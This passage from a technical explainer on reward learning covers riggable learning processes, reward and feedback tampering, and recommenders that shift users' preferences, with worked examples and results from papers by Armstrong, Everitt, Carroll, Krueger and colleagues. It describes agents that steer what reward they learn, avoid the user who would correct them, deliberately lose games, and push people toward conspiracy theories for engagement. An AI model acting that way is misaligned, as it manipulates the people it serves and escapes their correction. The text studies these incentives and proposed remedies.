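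The training simulator models changes in skill, but the coach that worked with people updated its belief by Bayes' rule alone, without a step to predict how the learner's skill had changed. An early slow lap therefore counted as much as a recent one, even though the lessons were meant to improve the learner's skill. Adding a prediction step would require an estimate of how fast each learner improves.

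Assistance also makes the learner's skill harder to infer, because a lap may be fast due to the coach's help. The learner therefore flew one lap alone after every three coached laps, which gave the coach a cleaner measure of her skill. A music service could similarly let a listener choose all her own music for an evening. Her choices would show her current taste without the influence of that evening's recommendations, but they would still reflect the effects of all the earlier ones.

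## Learning processes that the agent can steer

A service that plays someone jazz until she likes it changes her preference, but an agent can sometimes steer what it will later count as the right reward without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose a father and daughter share an account, and the service must follow the preference of whichever of them it asks first. The father prefers option B and the daughter prefers option A. Asking changes neither preference, but the service chooses whom to ask, so in effect it chooses its own reward function.

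*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of learning processes that an agent can steer. The theory applies to agents that pursue a reward function while still learning it, since an agent that starts acting only after the learning is over cannot steer the learning. Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, warns of a similar problem when an agent infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, and adds that an agent has to act while it is still learning if it is to ask its users questions.

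### From histories to reward functions

The agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this n times. The result is a complete *history*, h_n = a₁o₁a₂o₂…a_no_n. An *environment* μ gives the probability of each observation after any history and action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior over the possible ones. A *reward function* R gives each complete history a score. A *learning process* is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for reward functions:

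$$P(R \mid h_n)$$

The agent's policy affects the history, and the history determines which reward function counts:

policy → history → reward function

The environment also has an arrow into the history. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected score under whatever reward function it ends up with:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n)\, R(h_n)$$

A policy can therefore do well either by producing histories that score highly or by producing histories that lead the learning process to an easier reward function.

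This definition is broad enough to include rules that few people would call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language companion to the paper, describes a coin that someone has flipped and left on a rock. An agent starts with a probability of 1/2 for heads, and in an hour it may look at the coin and update, which seems like ordinary learning. But if the agent can also turn the coin over, the same prior and updating rule let it choose the answer.

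### Uninfluenceable and unriggable processes

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the history matters only as evidence about the environment. There must be some rule η(R | μ) that says which reward functions are right in each environment, such that

$$P(R \mid h_n) = \sum_\mu \eta(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n)$$

The causal graph then has a different shape:

policy → history ← environment → reward function

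No path of arrows leads from the policy to the reward function. The agent can still choose how much to learn about the environment, and therefore how sure it becomes about the right reward function.

*Unriggable* is a weaker condition that concerns only averages. Reward functions are functions with numerical values, so they can be averaged like numbers. The expected reward function after a complete history is

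$$e(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n)\, R$$

A process is unriggable if, after any history so far h_m, the quantity

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi)\, e(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*. The companion post calls the condition conservation of expected evidence. If the agent looks at the coin on the rock, it will become certain of heads or certain of tails, with equal probability. If it doesn't look, it will stay at 50–50. Both give the same average. Turning the coin to heads changes the average, and that makes the process riggable.

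Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whatever a Bayesian learner plans to do, it cannot expect its belief about the environment to move in any particular direction. Because the rule η is fixed, the same is true of its belief about the reward function.

Whether the music service's learning process is riggable depends on what the service is trying to learn. Suppose, as before, that each play of A may convert a B-lover. If the right reward function is the one the listener arrived with, the service's expected probability for A-lover is 0.5 under any policy, so the process is not riggable. If the right reward function is the one she has after three days, the process is riggable, because three plays of A raise that expected probability to 1 − 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.64, while three plays of B leave it at 0.5.

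### Asking a parent for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and treats the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", her reward function is R_B, and if it is "doctor", it is R_D. Reward is easier to get as a banker, so R_B gives her 10 whatever happens and R_D gives her 1. Her only action is to choose which parent to ask.

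The learning rule stays the same throughout. Whether she can steer it depends on what she believes about her parents:

| What the child believes | Expected reward function if she asks her mother | Expected reward function if she asks her father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents' answers are independent, each 50–50 | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
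| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

In the first case, facts about the world already determine which career is right, and either parent can tell her. In the third case, she gets 10 by asking her mother and 1 by asking her father, so she can choose her career by choosing which parent to ask.

The second case is less obvious because the two averages are equal. To see why the process is still influenceable, suppose that some rule η fixed the right career in each environment. When her mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of R_B. She can't tell whether her father would have agreed or said "doctor", so R_B must be right in both of the remaining environments. But if she had asked her father in the environment where he says "doctor", she would have become certain of R_D, so R_D must be right there too. No η can satisfy both requirements, so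 her choice of parent partly determines which career is right for her.

A learning process can become riggable through a small change in what the agent can do. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the private part of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who know the password. The process is uninfluenceable if the bot can only check passwords or ask users for them. But a bot that can write to users can also tell them the password while nominally asking for it. Armstrong and colleagues cite this case as a warning about slight changes to the environment.

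### Throwing a game of chess

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides which side an agent will play in a game of chess. On heads, it plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets the opposite reward function. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

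The agent has a 1/2 probability of getting the pro-white reward function whether it leaves things alone, which requires heads, or swaps, which requires tails, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent always earns its reward when its opponent wins. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap and then deliberately lose.

Unriggability constrains how often each reward function comes up. The swap changes the circumstances in which each one comes up, but not how often.

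### When an unriggable process is almost uninfluenceable

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in a qualified sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one, possibly on a larger set of environments, that gives every observation the same probability as the original and has the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same optimal policies.

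For the child whose parents answer independently, the construction gives this η:

| Environment | Right reward function |
|---|---|
| Both parents would say "banker" | 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D |
| The parents would disagree | 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D |
| Both parents would say "doctor" | 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B |

If her mother says "banker", the first two rows are equally likely and their average is R_B, so she behaves as she did under the original rule. She does so even though the "right" reward function in two of the four environments penalises success in the other career.

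*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a follow-up post from 2021, gives a simpler version with two environments, one for each answer the child could hear. The probability of the "banker" environment is the original probability that her mother would say "banker". Her father must be equally likely to say it, because otherwise the original process would have been riggable. Each possible history is then as likely as before.

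The two versions differ when more information arrives. Suppose the child overhears that her mother would say "banker". Under the original process, asking her mother now leads to R_B for certain, while asking her father still leads to either career with equal probability, so the process becomes riggable. The follow-up post points out that the equivalent uninfluenceable process is stable under extra information. A designer who relies on unriggability alone therefore needs the agent not to learn this kind of information.

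The equivalence also doesn't make the behaviour acceptable. The theorem covers the chess agent too, but the enlarged set has to include environments in which the coin's result depends on whether the agent asks for the swap. The companion post acknowledges that the construction may need such "impossible" environments. Including them makes the process count as uninfluenceable, but the agent still deliberately loses its games.

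### Losing reward by every standard

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose something that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Return to the child who knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", and suppose that asking her mother now costs 1 under either reward function:

| | She asks her mother | She asks her father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under R_B | 9 | 10 |
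| Score under R_D | 0 | 1 |

Asking her father scores 1 more than asking her mother, whichever career is right. But if she asks her mother, R_B will count and she will score 9, while if she asks her father, R_D will count and she will score 1, so she asks her mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*.

An agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to score lower than another under every possible reward function. Its expected reward function is the same whatever it does, so the policy that always scores higher also has the higher expected value.

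There is a proof that a learning process is riggable if and only if some *affine relabelling* of its reward functions makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling changes the reward functions that labels such as "banker" stand for, but keeps the rule that links histories to labels. It is affine if it preserves weighted averages, so that a 50–50 mixture of two old reward functions becomes a 50–50 mixture of the two new ones.

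The proof builds such a relabelling. If a process is riggable, there is some point at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions. Call these R₁ and R₂. The relabelling gives them the following scores:

| | The agent takes a | The agent takes a′ |
|---|---|---|
| R₁, which the agent expects to learn if it takes a | 1 | 2 |
| R₂, which the agent expects to learn if it takes a′ | −1 | 0 |

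The agent expects a score of 1 from a and 0 from a′, so it takes a, even though a′ is better by 1 under both reward functions.

The theorem doesn't imply that every riggable process leads to a sacrifice with the rewards it actually has. In the original career example, the child loses nothing by asking her mother. But that is true only because of the particular rewards in the example, and a designer who is still learning what the rewards should be can't count on them to prevent a sacrifice.

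### The gridworld runs

Armstrong and colleagues then put the parents in a small gridworld, where a robot moves one square per turn. Money lies just north of its starting square and a stethoscope just south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east, and the robot asks a parent by entering that parent's square. The first answer fixes its reward function. R_B gives 10 for the money, R_D gives 1 for the stethoscope, and every turn costs 0.1 under both. If the robot asks neither parent, it stays at 50–50 between R_B and R_D.

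They compared this ordinary agent with a *counterfactual* agent, for which the right reward function is always the one the mother would name, whether or not the robot asks her. They also used the mother's answer to score both agents. Each agent learned its policy by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, and they repeated each setup 1,000 times. The learned policies had these values:

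| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's policy | Reward by its own reckoning | True reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each 50–50 | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
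| The same answer, 50–50 which | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

With the first pair of parents, the ordinary agent's policy already depends on what the mother will say, but only an actual answer makes R_B count in full. The agent spends four extra turns on a pointless check. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions, so the detour is a sacrifice of the kind in the theorem.

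When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent does best by its own estimate if it never hears the answer. Without an answer, it values the money at half of 10, but hearing "doctor" would reduce that value to zero. The process is riggable even though the parents agree, because the agent can choose to ask nobody.

The third row covers the unriggable but influenceable process. The ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer. It averages 5.2 when the parents agree and gets −0.3 when they disagree. Each case happens half the time, so its true average is 2.45. This figure depends on the decision to treat the mother as correct. If the father's answer were correct, the ordinary agent would get its full 5.2. The agent's fault is that it chooses whose answer counts based on the length of the walk.

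These runs illustrate the theory more than they test it, because the agents have only 36 states and a reader can check every value by hand. But the runs do show that an agent can learn to avoid a question without planning to deceive anyone, since Q-learning involves no explicit reasoning about the parents.

### The reward that would have been written

The counterfactual agent is an instance of a general repair, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable learning process. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, the process is very riggable, because the agent can write the note itself. The repair is to tell it to maximise the reward that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still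 write its own note, but that note is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

To apply this to any learning process, the designer chooses a default policy π₀ and works out, for each environment, which histories the default would produce and which reward functions the original rule would then select:

$$\eta(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n)$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the agent's actual policy, so the new process is uninfluenceable. The result depends on the default as much as the definition of influence depends on the inaction policy. In the gridworld, the default was to walk to the mother. If it had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the right one.

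The agent also has to estimate what people would have said in a situation that never happened. A music service, for example, would have to predict what a listener would say she liked after a year without the service. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), for the agent to learn to do this, the causal mechanisms that produce people's answers must be stable and learnable, and must work the same way in the actual and hypothetical worlds.

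A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction. Suppose a user sees a robot scratching the floor and tells it to stop. If the robot had stayed off, she would have had no reason to say anything, so the reward function it would have learned in that case may not reflect her complaint.

Armstrong and colleagues also mention an algebraic fix, which adds a correction after each action to cancel any expected shift in the reward function. The resulting learning process is unriggable, but it can include reward functions such as 1.5R − 0.5R′, under which the agent gains by doing badly at R′.

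Their main concession is that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if humans can modify it while the agent is running, as people who change their minds may want to. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designer must settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and revise.

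### Diagrams of tampered feedback

Everitt and colleagues study the same problem by analysing the agent's incentives with *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal graphs with separate symbols for the agent's decisions, the rewards it maximises and everything else. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward.

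They distinguish the reward function the user intends from the one the agent's software currently uses, which the user may update with feedback. The agent's actions can then reach its reward by two routes:

action → state of the world → reward

action → implemented reward function → reward

The user wants the agent to use the first route. In *feedback tampering*, the agent uses the second by improperly influencing how the implemented reward function is learned. Armstrong and colleagues regard riggability as close to what Everitt and colleagues call an incentive for feedback tampering.

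A causal diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, since it takes the diagram as given. If the diagram leaves out a way for the agent to pressure its user, the analysis will miss the incentive to do so.

To compare designs, Everitt and colleagues use a gridworld in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the software initially rewards rocks. This mistake is corrected if the agent walks past the user. Two switches on the floor also change the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1.

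| How the agent evaluates a plan | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward function the software has at each later step | Sets both switches to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By the present reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behaviour | Avoids the user and the switches, and gathers rocks |
| By the present reward function, as though it would keep following it | Neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and gathers diamonds |
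| By its belief about what the user intends | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| By the reward function that a safe default policy would have led to | Gathers diamonds |

The second agent preserves its mistake because a corrected agent would stop gathering rocks. The third plans as though corrections won't affect its later actions, so it has no reason to prevent them.

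The last two are uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. Under certain assumptions, the only instrumental goal they can have regarding the user's feedback is to make it more informative. One is that nobody else reacts to the feedback or to the implemented reward function. An agent might change its reward function, for instance, if others could read it and would be persuaded that the agent would cooperate. Even the goal of making feedback more informative can be harmful, since an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to get more information.

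The agent that learns the user's intention directly needs a model of how the user reports that intention, as any preference learner does. Everitt and colleagues note that the usual model, which treats the user as roughly rational, doesn't describe feedback that the agent has corrupted.

A partial answer to the problem of run-time changes is for the agent to use an uninfluenceable learning process and plan as though nobody will ever replace it. The agent then has no incentive to resist if the user does replace the process. This keeps the user in control of the process, but it requires the agent to plan with a belief that may be false.

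### The dispute over assistance games

An assistance game fixes θ before the assistant's first action and makes the reward depend on θ itself. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that this does not prevent these problems, because the game leaves the model of the human largely open. He expected that an assistant able to predict and manipulate her would make her confirm, in words or actions, whichever reward function was easiest to maximise.

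Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor disagreed in the comments. Christiano replied that if preferences are causally upstream of everything the agent does, Bayesian updating conserves expected evidence, so the agent can't expect to steer what it learns in a chosen direction. He thought this held even when the model of the human was wrong. For example, if the designer assumes that people always report their preferences correctly, the agent believes that it can't change their reports and has no reason to try.

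In a numerical example from Taylor, an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Receiving it is worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't, and going without is worth 0. She will say afterwards whether she likes it, and the agent assumes that she will be right 80% of the time whether or not it gives her the drug. Giving her the drug has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and yields no extra information, so the agent doesn't do it.

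She then tried to reconstruct an agent that would behave as Armstrong feared. It would need one model to predict what the person will say and another to interpret it. Suppose the first model correctly predicts that anyone who receives heroin will say they like it, while the second still treats the statement as 80% reliable. The statement would raise the probability that the person likes heroin to 0.32/0.44 ≈ 0.73 and the estimated value of giving them heroin to about 2.3, so the agent would give it to them. Taylor and Christiano considered this a strange design that, as far as they knew, nobody had proposed.

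Armstrong answered that he had a different agent in mind, such as one that assumes people always act optimally. It predicts that the person will refuse heroin if left alone and ask for more if someone forces it on her. Both predictions fit a single fixed preference, which is to want heroin if and only if someone has forced it on her. The agent can believe she has this preference from the start, so evidence never shifts its belief in a predictable direction. Her behaviour doesn't reveal whether she would rather be left alone or have the drug forced on her, so whether the agent forces it on her depends on its prior.

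Christiano's reply seems right about an agent that plans with one Bayesian model and a fixed θ, because that learning process is uninfluenceable by definition. But the agent then depends on its model of the person, and Christiano doubted that anyone could write a good enough one. The two-model agent may also be less far-fetched than it seemed in 2016. An agent trained by trial and error can discover which actions lead to favourable reports, while a separate reward model keeps treating those reports as honest. The problem arises if training rewards the agent for its effect on what the reward model later learns.

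*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* later extended the problem to multiple agents. An agent may gain by manipulating other people, because their behaviour determines what rival agents learn to pursue. The paper proposes giving agents a prior that all humans have similar reward functions. Each agent can then learn about its own human from other people's actions, so it has more to lose by interfering with them. This reduces the incentive to manipulate as long as observing people is worth more to the agent than interfering with them. However, people's preferences may not be similar enough to justify the prior.

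Making the learning process uninfluenceable also does not stop the reward function itself from giving the agent a reason to change its teacher. One reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* imagined an agent that is certain, whatever happens, that the right reward function counts how often its teacher smiles. Its learning process is uninfluenceable because it has nothing left to learn, but it would still gain by giving the teacher a drug that makes people smile.

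## Why an agent can gain by changing the preference it serves

Like the agent that counts its teacher's smiles, an agent rewarded for satisfying someone can gain by changing her. It can give her a preference that is easier to satisfy. In the music example, A-lovers like A nine times in ten, while B-lovers like even B only six times in ten. A service rewarded for likes therefore does better with an A-lover, and it can turn a B-lover into an A-lover by playing A.

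### A decision model in which the reward function moves

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues describe such situations with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five components:

$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Θ is the set of preferences the person could come to hold under some policy, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. Otherwise this is an ordinary MDP, except that T updates the preference along with the state. Unlike in a HiP-MDP, the agent knows the current θ and how its actions affect it. Nobody knows this about a real person, but by assuming it we can see which problems would remain even if inference were perfect.

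One could instead make θ part of the state and use a single reward function, which would most naturally score each step by the preference the person holds at that step. The DR-MDP keeps the reward functions separate so that a designer can also score a step by a preference the person does not hold at the time. For example, someone can object today to a future in which she has been manipulated and is happy about it. The DR-MDP does not specify which preference should count, so the designer has to add an objective.

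Scoring each step by the current preference gives the *real-time reward* objective:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$$

H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent adds up reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in effect maximise this sum, because they count clicks, and each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The objective has some appeal, since the user at each moment is the one who experiences it. But the sum adds scores based on different preferences, so an agent can raise it by changing the preference used for scoring.

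### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for one step returns him to his natural preference. His two preferences score the actions as follows:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's natural preference | −100 | 10 |
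| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Bob begins with his natural preference. If the system always does nothing, it earns 10H. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one:

| Horizon H | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

For any horizon longer than 2, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, even though he would have strongly objected beforehand.

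Under real-time reward, a larger fixed penalty for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist only delays the problem. If the penalty at the first step were a million instead of 100, influencing him would still yield more total reward after about 11,100 steps. A defender of real-time reward could argue that Bob's natural preference should make the penalty grow with the horizon, since the change is so bad for him. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then inflate his own scores in response, and neither side would ever have reason to stop.

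The two preferences do not even have to disagree about what the system should do. Carroll and colleagues give another example with these rewards:

| | Influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original preference | 0 | 5 |
| Influenced preference | 20 | 25 |

Both preferences rate doing nothing 5 points higher than influencing the person. But influence moves her to the second row, where every score is 20 points higher, and doing nothing moves her back. Over ten steps, a system that always does nothing earns 50, while a system that influences her on every step except the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. This resembles the sacrifice that a riggable learning process can produce, where an agent chooses something worse under every reward function it might learn.

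Higher scores show that the person is better off only if a score of 20 under one preference means the same as a score of 20 under another, which philosophers dispute. Summing the scores already assumes they are comparable, so the total can't show whether she is better off. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the person's judgement here, since both of her preferences agree.

An agent can also influence a person's preference without persuading her. In a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues adapt, a person and a robot make soup, and each soup needs three onions and one plate. The person gets a small bonus for each item she carries if she enjoys that job, and doing a job makes her enjoy it more. She can earn a bonus of 3 per soup if she enjoys only onions, but only 1 if she enjoys only plates. The robot can therefore raise real-time reward by standing in front of the plates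 until she gives up and carries onions.

### When influence is optimal

An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every policy that is optimal under it influences the preference, where influence is again measured against the inaction policy. If at least one optimal policy did not influence the preference, a designer could choose that policy without losing reward.

This definition also covers side effects. Suppose a record label pays the service a commission for each play of A, and the service maximises commission. Its only optimal policy is to play A every day, which converts B-lovers, so the objective creates an incentive to influence even though the conversions earn the service nothing. This case would not count as an instrumental goal in the causal diagrams of the previous section, because there the change itself must increase the reward.

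Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward creates an incentive to influence in a simple class of DR-MDPs, provided the horizon is long enough. Their Theorem 1 has these conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and every action has a certain outcome.
- There are two possible preferences, θ_old and θ_new, and the person starts with θ_old.
- A particular action in a state the agent can reach changes θ_old to θ_new, and nothing changes it back.

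Let r̄ be the long-run average of real-time reward per step, and s′ the state just after the influence. The theorem requires some policy π and some positive ε for which

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{new}}) - \max_{\pi' \text{ never influences}} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_{\text{old}}) > \varepsilon$$

In words, the agent can earn a higher average after changing the preference than it ever could by leaving it alone.

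The proof compares a one-off loss with a recurring gain. The agent needs a fixed number of steps to reach the right state and influence the person, so the reward it loses during them does not depend on the horizon. After that, it gets over ε more reward per step on average than any policy that leaves the preference alone. Because the number of states is finite, such a policy eventually cycles, and it can beat its best long-run average only by a fixed total amount. Over a long enough horizon, the recurring gain therefore exceeds these fixed amounts combined.

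Bob's case differs slightly because doing nothing changes him back. If his conversion were permanent, the average per step would be 100 with influence and 10 without, a gain of 90. The first step with influence yields −100 instead of 100, a shortfall of 200. Since 200/90 is about 2.2, influence would give the higher total from the third step on.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. It covers both bad influence and good influence, such as a tutor getting a bored pupil to enjoy mathematics.

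### How many days it takes to pay

Conversion in the music example is a matter of chance, so the theorem does not apply as stated, but the likes are easy to count. Suppose the service knows that a listener is a B-lover. If it always plays B, it expects 0.6H likes over H days. If it always plays A, the sum worked out earlier for ten days becomes

$$0.9H - 6\left(1 - 0.9^H\right)$$

The last column below is for a service that can also see each morning whether she has converted:

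| Days | Always play B | Always play A | Best plan if the service sees her taste daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 7.23 |
| 17 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| 30 | 18.0 | 21.3 | 21.4 |

Always playing A overtakes always playing B at 17 days. A service that sees her taste can do better, because it can try to convert her and return to B if time is running out. With n days left, including today, playing A to a B-lover costs 0.3 likes today. It has a 0.1 chance of converting her, which is worth 0.3 likes on each of the n − 1 later days if the alternative is to play B from then on. The attempt pays if

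$$0.1 \times 0.3 \times (n - 1) > 0.3$$

so it is strictly better with 12 or more days left. (With more time, the service could also try again tomorrow, which makes today's attempt less valuable than this formula suggests, but never by enough to reverse the choice.) A service that sees only likes and dislikes can adjust less precisely, so influence first becomes optimal for it somewhere between 12 and 17 days.

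By the listener's original taste, 17 days of A are worth 17 × 0.3 = 5.1, compared with 10.2 for B. The service has gained a tenth of a like by its own measure, but it has halved the value of the music by her original taste.

A planner that wrongly treats her taste as fixed would always play B, so its mistake happens to protect her from conversion. But a service can benefit from conversion without modeling it. If it played A to some B-lovers and B to others for a month and compared the totals, it would find that A earns more.

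### What a shorter horizon can and cannot prevent

A music service that plans no more than eleven days ahead gains nothing from converting a B-lover, but a short horizon does not always remove the incentive to influence a preference. Some earlier papers recommended short horizons, while others found influence that was optimal even for an agent looking only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues explain this disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon.

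A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes fifty conversations to change someone's politics, an agent trained on ten-conversation episodes can never complete that change within a training episode.

It also gives influence more time to pay for itself, as it did with Bob and the B-lover.

But a longer horizon can expose the costs of influence too. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which attracts readers now and makes them distrust the site later. With some invented numbers:

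| | Ordinary news | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Reader who trusts the site | 3 | 4 |
| Disillusioned reader | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that one piece of clickbait permanently disillusions a reader. A site that plans only for today shows her clickbait and earns 4, then earns 1 a day from ordinary news, for a total of 13 over ten days. Ordinary news throughout would have earned 30. The site changed her preference because it ignored the consequences, and it gained nothing from the change.

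A site that plans all ten days together shows news for nine days and clickbait on the last, for a total of 31. If the site instead plans only two days ahead and makes a new plan every morning, its best plan is always news today and clickbait tomorrow, so it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it. Carroll and colleagues therefore distinguish the length of an episode from the depth of planning, either of which can be called the "horizon".

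According to the same paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test of them succeeded. However, a longer horizon might let a recommender learn to make viewing addictive, so removing one kind of influence can introduce another.

Influence also need not become steadily more or less attractive as the horizon grows. In one example, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9 on the third, falling by 1 each step after that. Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15. In another example, it is optimal for every odd horizon and no even one. These examples are contrived, but they show that shortening the horizon does not always make an agent safer.

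### Hiding an incentive from the learner

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs, for example by changing what users like or which users stay. The argument for short horizons is that such a change can improve only future performance, so a learner that optimises only present performance does not detect the benefit and has no reason to cause the change.

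They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. For example, a recommender's incentive to drive away unpredictable users may be present but hidden if its algorithm gets no data on how its recommendations affect which users return.

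To find which algorithms keep such incentives hidden, Krueger and colleagues built simple tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers with mean 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them makes the other non-random on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next prediction easier. The learner passes if it ignores this opportunity.

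Ordinary gradient descent passed, but adding *population-based training* often led to failure, even though the loss function was the same. This method runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner was still trained only to reduce its present error, but the selection step compared learners after several rounds, so it could favour those that had made their own later task easier.

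In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises its reward in the next round. An agent that gives future reward no weight should always defect, but agents trained with population-based training or Q-learning sometimes learned to cooperate.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, designing the simulation so that recommendations changed users' interests. Population-based training made the interests drift earlier, faster and further. As a remedy, they tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner stayed to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

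A designer may also think a system is more short-sighted than it is. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube, which in 2016 chose each recommendation to maximise watch time over the user's whole session. The algorithm made one choice at a time, but its measure of success included everything the user watched afterwards in that session. With repeated retraining, such a system can learn to plan ahead.

### Recommenders trained on simulated users

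These examples show that influence can be optimal, but training may not find an optimal policy. Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained recommender policies on simulated users. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting at around 130 degrees. Users in some parts of the circle chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The simulated users' preferences drifted towards whatever would be convenient given the content they expected to see.

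The researchers compared a one-step recommender with a recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. The reinforcement learning recommender moved users far from their initial preferences and gathered them in one region of the circle. The one-step recommender moved them the same way, but much less.

The researchers then changed the training objective by adding two terms. One scores the chosen items by the user's initial preferences. The other scores them by the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that picked at random, which stands in for having no recommender. All three terms had equal weight, and the table shows the average total for each:

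| Recommender | Scored by current preferences | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but its choices would have scored slightly below zero under the users' initial preferences. The penalty made that score positive and reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight.

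These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be expensive and risky with real people. The researchers therefore repeated the training inside a user model learned from logged choices. The penalty still worked. On the original simulated users, the policy trained with it scored 5.61 by initial preferences, compared with −1.24 without it. The learned model was less reliable for measuring harm. It estimated the score of the unpenalised recommender from the table at 1.28 by initial preferences, when the true figure was −0.08, though it ranked the policies in the right order overall.

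Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which reinforcement learning would learn to change preferences, so their experiment shows that an ordinary algorithm can learn to do this, but not how often it would happen elsewhere. The penalty also discourages good changes. Krueger and colleagues point out that an agent with no incentive to change someone's preferences is different from one with an incentive to preserve them. They say the first is often better, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

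### Language models trained on user approval

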